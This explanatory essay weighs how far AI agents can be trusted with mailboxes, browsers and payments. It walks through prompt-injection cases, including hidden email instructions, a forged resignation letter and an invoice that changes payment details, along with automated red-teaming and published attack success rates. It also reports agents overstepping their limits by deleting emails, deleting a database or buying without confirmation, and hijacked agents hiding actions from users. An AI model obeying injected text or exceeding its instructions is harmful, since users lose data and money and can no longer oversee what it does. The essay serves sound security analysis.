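# How far to trust AI agents with sensitive tasks, and how security assurance should change that trust

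## What trusting an AI agent involves and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages or buying things, as well as answering questions. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that text into searches, clicks and other actions.

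Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a mailbox by filing newsletters, flagging urgent messages and answering the easy ones. The mailbox contains last year's tax papers, which include the user's income, address and bank account number. It also contains an email from a stranger who wants those papers. The agent needs signed-in access to sort the mailbox, so the user lets it work within their own account, where it can open or send almost anything the user could. This is a sensitive task, meaning one that gives the agent private data, signed-in accounts or money, or whose result is hard to undo.

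The stranger's email has a line of invisible type below its friendly text, asking any AI that reads it for the tax papers. If the agent sends them, the stranger has succeeded with a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads so that it serves the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to answer the night's email and it ends up sharing bank statements with an attacker. OpenAI advises users to ask for specific things, because an instruction as broad as "take whatever action is needed" leaves hidden text more room to mislead the model. It also recommends keeping the agent logged out of accounts when the task doesn't need them. That works for tasks like holiday research, but an agent can't answer email without access to the mailbox.

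Criminals already send such emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on a campaign analysed by the security firm Barracuda, in which the same email targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. It carried a password-protected attachment that led to malware or stolen credentials, along with hidden text that might make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

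### Why the agent cannot simply ignore the stranger

Developers tell agents never to take orders from an email, and this helps. But the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), processed by the same layers. As a result, according to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), there is no hard boundary between instructions and data. Developers can label the email as outside material, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes labels, delimiters and written warnings as good engineering practice that falls short of a security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even when its label contradicts that.

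Programmers have fixed a similar problem in older software called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a request is data, so the database engine never executes that part. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token and don't distinguish data from instructions. David C instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that builders can reduce the likelihood and impact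 of an attack but should expect some risk to remain. OpenAI has conceded the same about its own agents. A system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that the limit is built into the design. Part of their argument is a standard result about guessing. Take a piece of the model's internal representation of a text and ask whether it came from a trusted instruction or from untrusted content, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

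½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie inside the model. It is 1 if their representations never overlap and 0 if they coincide. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector still errs 1% of the time.

Some overlap is certain for single words, since "send" enters the model as the same string of numbers whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the deeper representations, which take context into account, also overlap, though measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest the assumption is fair. The proof also relies on the point that a finite amount of training can't certify a model against the endless ways of encoding the same message. These arguments are a good reason not to expect a guarantee from the model itself. They don't provide an estimate of how often attacks work, because a model that mistakes the source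 of some text won't necessarily take a harmful action, such as mailing out a tax return. The result also doesn't cover designs in which separate software outside the model decides which actions to allow.

### Trust and trustworthiness

If no guarantee is available, handing over the mailbox is a matter of trust. Most researchers start from a definition in management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to what another party does, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. Because trust requires vulnerability, Mayer and colleagues don't count it as trust when an employee cooperates with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, which leaves the employee with little to lose.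 Similarly, a limit that stops the agent from sending attachments at all makes the user less vulnerable, and so reduces how much trust the task requires.

Mayer and colleagues traced a person's trustworthiness to ability (having the skills for the job), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts them) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). They also held that trust is specific to a domain. A firm may trust a gifted analyst with its figures but not with a call to an important customer.

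In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines. Ability became performance, meaning what the system does and how reliably. Integrity became process, meaning whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence became purpose, meaning whether people use the system for what its designers intended. The scheme fits machines only loosely. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) remark in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that ability translates fairly well to software, but benevolence and integrity do not. Prompt injection makes the fit worse, because one email can change whom the agent is serving halfway through a task without changing its ability.

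Trust in an AI agent is the user's willingness to depend on it when its failure would hurt them. Trustworthiness is how well the agent behaves, including under attack, whatever the user believes. Lee and See were mainly interested in calibration, which is how well trust matches the system's real capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit.

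Trust can also be more or less specific. In Lee and See's terms, trusting an agent as a whole has low functional specificity, while trusting it to file newsletters but not to send attachments has more. Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time, so trust should change when the situation changes what the agent can do.

### Error, hijacking and overreach

An agent managing a mailbox can make harmful mistakes without any attacker involved. It might file a letter from the tax office under newsletters, so that the user misses a deadline. This is an honest error, in which the agent does its assigned job badly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. By reliability they mean qualities such as getting the same result when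 a task is repeated, handling a rephrased request, and giving a usable signal of when the agent is likely to fail. They excluded deliberate attacks, so their results don't show how reliable agents are under attack.

In a hijacking, an attacker uses something the agent reads, such as an email from a stranger, to try to steer the agent toward the most valuable thing it can reach. Errors have no chosen target, so a message misfiled by mistake lands in a random folder, which is usually harmless.

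An agent can also exceed its instructions without anyone steering it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails from Yue's real, larger inbox, and that Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. Rabanser and colleagues mention two similar cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

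The line between this and honest error is blurry. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's own explanation that the agent lost the instruction during "context compaction", when software shortens a long working record to fit what the model can handle. If that is right, the rule was missing from the record the agent was working from, so the agent didn't override it. The distinction hardly matters to the user, but it does show that an instruction typed to an agent is less reliable than a setting in a program.

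### When to delegate

These failures can go into one rule. Delegate a task when

benefit > (chance of error × its cost) + (chance of meeting an attack × chance that it succeeds × its cost)

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Overreach belongs in the error term, since it needs no attacker. The benefit is the gain over doing the task by hand, and it should account for the user's own mistakes, because people also mistype account numbers and pay fake invoices. The attack term includes two probabilities because an agent may read a hostile email and still carry on with its work. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and notes that a detector trained to spot injections doesn't measure whether attacks succeed.

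Here is the rule at work for a single agent on two tasks. Every figure is invented.

| Invented figures | Restaurant booking | Bank transfer for an emailed invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (time saved) | $5 | $5 |
| Chance of error | 2% | 2% |
| Average cost of an error | $20 | $100 |
| Chance of meeting an attack | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $50 | $8,000 |
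| Expected loss | $0.40 | $10.00 |

The booking is worth delegating. Almost all of its expected loss comes from ordinary mistakes, such as reserving a table on the wrong night, and attacks add a tenth of a cent. The transfer isn't worth delegating, because errors cost $2 on average and attacks $8, against a benefit of $5. The agent is equally error-prone and equally easy to hijack in both cases, but the tasks differ in how much can be lost and how likely someone is to attempt an attack. There is therefore no general answer to whether the agent is trustworthy.

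Risk is classically expressed as chance multiplied by cost. Rabanser and colleagues use this approach in their safety score, crediting a 1981 formulation by Kaplan and Garrick. They don't average that score with their other measures, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can look fine on average. The rule above has the same weakness. It treats one chance in a thousand of losing $8,000 as equal to a certain loss of $8, which is reasonable for someone who could absorb the loss but wrong for someone who needs the $8,000 for rent. The second person should enter a much higher cost, and so should anyone whose tax papers are at stake, because a bank can't refund that kind of loss.

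### Why the attack numbers are hard to know

If the chance that a transfer encounters an attack is 1% rather than the 5% in the table, the expected loss drops to $3.60 and the transfer becomes worth delegating. The decision therefore depends on a probability that no user knows and even the companies can only guess at.

Errors can occur regardless of the user's wealth, but attackers choose their targets by weighing what an attack costs against what it might bring in. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for known injection patterns in an archive of the public web that takes in two to three billion pages a month. Most of what it found was crude: pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and experiments by website owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects more as agents become more valuable to hijack and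 attacks become cheaper to mount. If Google is right, the chance of meeting an attack will depend partly on how many people trust agents with something worth stealing. The search skipped pages behind a login, so it is of little use for judging the risk to a mailbox. Barracuda's findings are more relevant to that risk. One of its examples was an invoice email with hidden text telling the AI to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details, which closely matches the bank transfer in the table. But as Mascellino noted, Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign it had analysed was.

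Experience is also a poor guide, because a well-concealed attack gives the user no sign that anything went wrong. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which the agent's final message to the user had to give no sign of the attack or the harmful action. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message instructs the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user receives a summary that looks harmless. The agent's log of actions would reveal the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can usefully inspect such long logs. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. These rates don't belong in the table, because the contestants could see the conversation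 beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues present the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind and make no claim about how often such attacks happen in real life.

Even without concealment, a user would wait a long time for evidence that the agent was unsafe. At the invented rates above, one transfer in a thousand goes to a thief, so someone who delegates ten transfers a month would expect about eight years between thefts. Each month without a theft would look like proof that the agent was safe.

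The agent wouldn't stay the same for eight years anyway, because companies replace the model, add tools and adjust the defences. OpenAI describes automated monitors that it can update rapidly to block newly discovered attacks, and attackers revise their methods in turn. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. An update may make the agent safer or introduce a new vulnerability, and a user who has watched it behave well for a month usually can't tell which.

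## ChatGPT Atlas and the comparison with a competent colleague

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Paying users could switch on an agent mode that let ChatGPT open tabs, click and type in their browser, where they were often already signed in to email, shops and a bank. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer, and it would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

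*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reported that within two days Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that people should eventually be able to trust the agent with their browser as they would their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". By December the wording had become "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". OpenAI has always described this as a goal and has not said that any of its agents meets it.

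The standard is easy to grasp, because most people have some idea of which colleagues they would trust to use their inbox unsupervised. But it's vague about what the colleague may do with that access. A firm can think highly of an accountant, for example, and still require a second signature on large payments.

### How OpenAI attacks its own agent

The December wording comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which announced a security update to the agent. The update resulted from red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI already employed people to do this, and it now also had an automated attacker, a language model it had trained to write prompt injections.

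OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts so that it becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The attacker drafts an injection, such as the text of an email, and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. The record is much more useful than a pass or fail result because it can show where the agent began to treat the text as suspicious. OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from outside users, including criminals, and hopes this will keep its own attacker ahead of theirs.

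Reinforcement learning suits training an automated attacker because a serious attack, such as a fraudulent bank transfer, takes many steps, and whether it worked is clear only at the end. According to OpenAI, the trained attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

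In OpenAI's published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, takes the instructions as genuine and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of this kind, concentrating on those that still worked, and gave the retrained model to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring and other software around the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reported that the updated agent catches the resignation email and asks the user what to do. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the agent's weakness to that attack. It is hard to judge how much safer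 the agent became overall, because the December post included no attack success rates from before or after the retraining.

Retraining makes a bad decision less likely but can't rule it out. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". A deterministic guarantee is a limit enforced by ordinary software, which holds whatever the AI model decides. "Challenging" understates the difficulty, since OpenAI also expects prompt injection never to be fully solved.

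The attackers have since become much stronger. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successor that trained alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for breaking the defenders, and rewarded the defenders for resisting it and finishing their original tasks. In OpenAI's copy of the competition held by Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red found a working attack against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers had succeeded in 13%. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

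The gap between 84% and 13% is a problem for anyone who relies on human testing alone, because an agent that resisted people in most scenarios was still open to attack in most of them. More encouragingly, the same work reported that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in 2026. However, OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train that model, so the figure mostly measures resistance to a familiar attacker. Direct injections are also less worrying for email users than attacks through tools and outside content, which include emails from strangers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported higher success rates for these attacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6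 Sol and less likely to make unauthorised transactions, but gave no rates for either claim.

### What became of Atlas

Atlas lasted less than a year. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said it would stop working on 9 August 2026, and OpenAI now labels the launch announcement as deprecated. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, attributed the closure to OpenAI merging Atlas and its coding tool into a single ChatGPT desktop app, so security doesn't seem to have been the reason.

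The agent has therefore moved to the desktop app, which has more capabilities. The app includes a browser that can sign in to accounts and download files, and a separate browser on OpenAI's servers where agents work remotely. 9to5Mac reports that the built-in browser supports autofill, password management and extensions, and that OpenAI recommends its extension for Google's Chrome browser when a task needs an existing signed-in session. When Atlas launched, one of its agent's safeguards was a ban on downloading files. The models have become harder to hijack since then, but a successful hijacking could now affect more.

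### The limits on a customer-service worker

In November 2025, OpenAI called prompt injection a type of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) used that comparison to argue about how agents should be designed.

Early injections were often blunt commands planted on a web page, and newer models have become better at ignoring them. The attacks that work best now look more like social engineering. OpenAI reproduced one, an email that outside researchers had reported in 2025. The email follows up on restructuring materials that the reader had supposedly flagged at a meeting last Thursday, and lists a few tasks. It then says that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system" that the attacker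 controls. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

That figure comes from one request, in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about "my new employee process". The request was broad and happened to match the attacker's story. A user who had asked for a list of unread newsletters would presumably have been safer. Even so, half is a very high rate for an email that used no technical tricks in the part OpenAI printed.

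Some companies sell filters meant to detect malicious text passing between an agent and the outside world. OpenAI argues that these filters don't usually catch attacks like this one, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. It therefore assumes that some manipulation will succeed and tries to limit the resulting harm.

The comparison is with a customer-service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Customers will sometimes lie to the worker or threaten them. The employer gives the worker rules but expects someone to get around them eventually, so ordinary software caps the refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position should have, and to build the same ones for the agent.

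For ChatGPT, this means watching for a dangerous combination of a source and a sink. A source lets an attacker influence the agent, as a stranger's email can. A sink is an ability that becomes harmful in the wrong context. Opening a web address can be a sink because, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, a browser sends the whole address to the site, and sites commonly log it. If an agent opens an address with the user's salary added to the end, the site receives the salary. A check called Safe Url tries to detect when an address would carry information from the conversation to a third party. When it does, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for permission, or blocks the request. OpenAI has since added stricter limits, including an optional setting called Lockdown Mode.

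This version of the comparison is much more modest than the one with a trusted colleague. Employers cap the refunds a worker can issue so that the job requires less trust, not because they believe the worker can't be deceived.

### Two critics and a partial reply

The Decoder already called the comparison misleading in December, when OpenAI likened prompt injection to online scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. It argued that people can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models. Equating the two shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it's acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

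In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the colleague standard itself. Willison would let a trusted friend use a signed-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, and an AI system can't be held accountable in this way. Willison also holds that in security "99% is a failing grade", since a motivated attacker will look for whatever gets through. For example, if an agent has a 99% chance of resisting each attack, independently of the others, and an attacker sends it 100 different emails, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

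Willison also complained that OpenAI leaves security decisions to users, which is an unfair burden on almost anyone. OpenAI asks users to keep the agent signed out where possible, sign in only to the sites a task requires, give the agent narrow instructions, and check each confirmation request, including whether the information about to be shared is appropriate. It also asks them to watch the agent while it works on a sensitive site such as a bank, which OpenAI compares to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.

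Willison thought the signed-out mode very smart, and it's the best of these safeguards because an agent can't misuse an account it has no access to, but it's useless for tasks that need the mailbox. Narrow instructions reduce the risk without removing it. The request for an out-of-office reply was about as narrow as requests get, and it still wasn't safe. Confirmations protect only people who read them, and it takes experiments to find out whether people do. OpenAI had also built a "Watch Mode" that was supposed to pause the agent when the user looked away from a sensitive site, but when Willison tried it on an online bank and on the programming site GitHub, the agent didn't pause.

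OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered either critic directly, and its March argument is the closest it has come to a reply. The argument partly answers The Decoder's charge about responsibility, because building caps and blocks is the company's job. It doesn't address Willison's point about accountability. Nor does it refute the claim that the flaw is technical, but that claim matters less than it first appears to, because a bank's limit on daily transfers restricts losses whether the weakness is in a tired clerk or a language model.

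### How often people fall for phishing

The Decoder's claim that people can learn to resist scams does badly when tested. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. Each month every employee received one fake email from a set of ten, and failed if they clicked on the link. The researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups. After a failure, four groups saw different kinds of training page, and the control group saw only an error message.

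Failure rates depended mostly on the email. The rate was 1.8% for a fake notice about resetting an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about a change to the vacation policy. About one employee in ten clicked in a typical month. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, 3.5% had clicked four times or more, and one person had fallen for every email.

Training made little difference. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points below the control group's. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. This was partly because people ignored the lessons, and more than half of training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An earlier workplace study, *Phishing in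 Organizations* (2021) by Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun, found that voluntary training of this sort didn't help and might make people more susceptible.

Models seem to learn to resist attacks better than people do. One family of attacks, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. No phishing course has improved people's resistance nearly as much. But this improvement is against a known type of attack, and the next type may be one that nobody has trained models to resist.

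The 30.8% for the vacation email and the 0.5% to 8.5% that Dziemian and colleagues measured for agents measure different things, so they don't show that agents are already safer than people. Ho and colleagues counted clicks, but a click is only the start of most phishing attacks, and some of those who clicked would have stopped before entering a password. In the competition, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also hid it from the user. This stricter test makes the agents look better.

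The attackers were different too. The hospital's emails came from a training company's standard templates, and each employee got one a month. The competition's contestants were trying to win prize money, and they could watch how the agent responded and try again. A skilled fraudster with the same advantages would surely fool more than 31% of hospital staff. But the hospital also let its fake emails past the spam filters, which would normally have stopped some of them. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same inboxes and tasks, set equally determined attackers on both, and count the same harm.

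The hospital data show that an ordinary, competent employee isn't hard to fool, given enough attempts. OpenAI's standard is an unusually security-aware colleague, who would do better than the average nurse or accountant. But such colleagues are hard to identify in advance, since hundreds of employees avoided seven fake emails in a row and then clicked on the eighth.

### Where the agent differs from a colleague

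People and agents also fail at different things. A busy employee might well click on a fake notice about vacation days, but no competent colleague asked to write an out-of-office reply would resign on someone's behalf because of instructions in an email. Agents, in turn, avoid some human mistakes because they don't get tired at the end of a shift. So even if people and agents failed equally often overall, a user's instincts about which emails are dangerous would be a poor guide to which ones might fool the agent.

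Benevolence and integrity help protect the colleague from manipulation. Someone who wishes the user well has a reason to phone before sending a resignation letter, and someone with principles won't send the payroll to a stranger just because the stranger claims to be authorised. These qualities still help when the colleague has been partly deceived. Developers can train an agent to behave in much the same way, as when the updated Atlas stopped to ask about the resignation email. But this depends on the agent recognising that something is wrong, which a good injection prevents.

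A colleague's track record is at least about the same person from one year to the next. In the eleven months after Atlas launched, OpenAI replaced the browser and released several new models, so a user's good experience with the agent in November 2025 is evidence about software that no longer exists.

Scale is probably the difference that worries security teams most. Even the best of the hospital's fake emails failed with 69% of its recipients, and in a real attack some of those people would have reported it. Every user of an AI model relies on copies of the same system, so an attack that works on one copy has a good chance of working on many others, and may even work on a competitor's model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several families of models, although contestants may have inflated this result by adapting one another's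 successful attacks. Copies don't all fail together, since the restructuring email worked only half the time on the same request, but that success rate would be more than enough for an attacker with a thousand targets.

The same uniformity also helps the defence. OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users and send everyone a fix, whereas a hospital can't retrain 20,000 people overnight. Willison counts OpenAI's ability to do this as a real advantage, though it doesn't protect the first users attacked.

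An agent's speed mostly helps the attacker. A colleague who has been talked into a fraudulent payment still has to find the invoice and log in to the bank, and may have second thoughts while doing so. An agent can complete those steps before the user notices, unless the software forces it to pause.

### Who bears the loss

Srini Devadas, a professor at MIT, told Nolan that if attackers trick the assistant, "it is as if you were tricked". The user is likely to bear the loss, though the law is less settled than his remark suggests.

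When an employee causes a loss, the employer usually bears it. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, outsiders harmed by an employee's carelessness at work can claim against the firm, which often has insurance. The firm can then discipline or dismiss the employee, and that prospect makes most people careful. A user can't discipline an agent, and cancelling the subscription costs OpenAI a few dollars a month but has no effect on the agent.

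Contract law offers only limited help. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If a hijacked agent orders a television, the shop can argue that the user bought it, and the user can reply that a criminal was in control. The Act dates from 1999 and wasn't written to address that dispute.

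Payment law protects consumers better, at least in cases of plain theft. In the United States, Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, to as little as $50 if they report a stolen card quickly. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If a prompt injection caused an agent to make a transfer, either the bank or the user might win the dispute. The bank could argue that the user handed over their login by signing the agent in to their account. The user could answer that the regulation protects people whose login a thief obtains by fraud, and that a prompt injection is much the same.

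The company that made the agent may not cover the loss, because consumer software terms usually cap what the maker owes. OpenAI told Atlas users at launch to weigh the trade-offs themselves. Anyone applying the delegation rule to a bank transfer should therefore count the full sum as the cost of a successful attack.

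## Claude in Chrome and what published attack rates tell a user

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets its Claude models read pages, click, type and fill in forms using the user's existing logins. It therefore exposes people to much the same dangers as Atlas did. Since the first pilot, Anthropic has published the extension's attack success rates, which are the share of attempted prompt injections that succeed in a given test.

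The published attack success rate for Claude in Chrome fell from 23.6% in August 2025 to zero in the summer of 2026. Claude became harder to hijack in that time, but Anthropic also changed the test more than once, and a fair number of attacks could still succeed despite a zero on a test of this size.

### Four tests of one browser agent

Anthropic announced the pilot in August 2025 with results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Its own testers planted malicious instructions and counted how often Claude carried them out. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with the safeguards built for the pilot. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking the user. Anthropic also tested a small separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions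 hidden in a tab's title. The safeguards cut the success rate on that set from 35.7% to zero, though about one attack in nine still succeeded in the larger test.

In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan and reported results from a new test. An automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and made 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic calculated success rates only from the attacks Claude encountered. Against Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, 8.0% of these attacks succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved safeguards. Anthropic rounded the second figure to 1%, called it a "meaningful risk" and said that no browser agent is immune.

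Anthropic described an expanded version of the browser test in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model. The test had 389 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. The attack success rate was 0.49% without safeguards and 0.08% with the latest ones.

The extension became generally available on all paid plans in August 2026. By then, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the original test worked on Anthropic's newest models even without safeguards, so the company replaced it with a test that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reported that 3.70% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none with them, across 129 scenarios with 10 attempts at each.

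| Test | Attacker and size | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot | Anthropic's testers; 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker; 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Automated attacker; 10 attempts at each of 389 scenarios | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| 2026, Opus 5 | Professional red-teamers' attacks; 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0% |

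The rows don't form a trend, because the attacks got better between tests. The right-hand column looks like a steady fall to zero, but reading the column beside it the same way would mean that Opus 5 is more than seven times as easy to hijack as Opus 4.6, which is almost certainly false. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the model Claude Mythos Preview, includes Opus 4.6's score on a later and harder browser test. Attackers broke Opus 4.6 in 80.41% of scenarios without safeguards and 7.43% with them. In the test from its own system card, they had broken it in under 3% of scenarios without safeguards.

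The November figure also rose when Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 through the newer test. With the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, 16.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 1.4% Anthropic had reported at the time. Some settings differed between the two runs. Anthropic had also replaced the model that grades the results, but the new grader produces fewer false positives, so that change shouldn't have raised the rate. Someone who installed the extension in November because of the 1% figure was using a product that better attackers could have hijacked in about one in six attempts.

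Comparisons within a single test are much more reliable. On the newer test, before safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. Both models faced the same set of attacks, so this is good evidence that the model itself improved.

The zero also depends on a set of safeguards called auto mode. Probes scan incoming material, such as a web page, and warn Claude about anything that looks like an injection. A classifier, a program trained to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, then checks what Claude is about to do and blocks actions that don't fit the user's request. These safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without auto mode and none with it.

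Anthropic argues that the probes and the classifier fail independently, so an attack has to defeat both. This is plausible for crude attacks but less convincing for an email like the fake invoice Barracuda found, which changed a supplier's payment details. The injected text reads like ordinary business correspondence, and if the user has asked Claude to pay the invoice, the harmful payment looks like what they wanted. An attack that gets past the probes for that reason has a better than average chance of getting past the classifier too.

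Safeguards can also raise false alarms, which attack success rates don't measure. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded in 0.77% of browser scenarios with its updated safeguards, compared with 0.26% with the previous version, or three scenarios out of 389 instead of one. The update also cut false alarms in real use to a fifteenth of their former level. It was probably worthwhile overall, since people tend to switch off or ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

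### The same model in different settings

Opus 4.6 has the most extreme pair of results Anthropic has published. Both come from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. Shade could make up to 200 attempts at each attack goal. It never succeeded when Claude was writing code, with or without safeguards. When Claude was controlling a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, Shade succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

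These large percentages come from a very small test. They match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's Opus 5 card lists 14 scenarios for its screen-control test. Readers can easily mistake the percentages for the chance that the 200th attempt works. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards and 9.7% with them.

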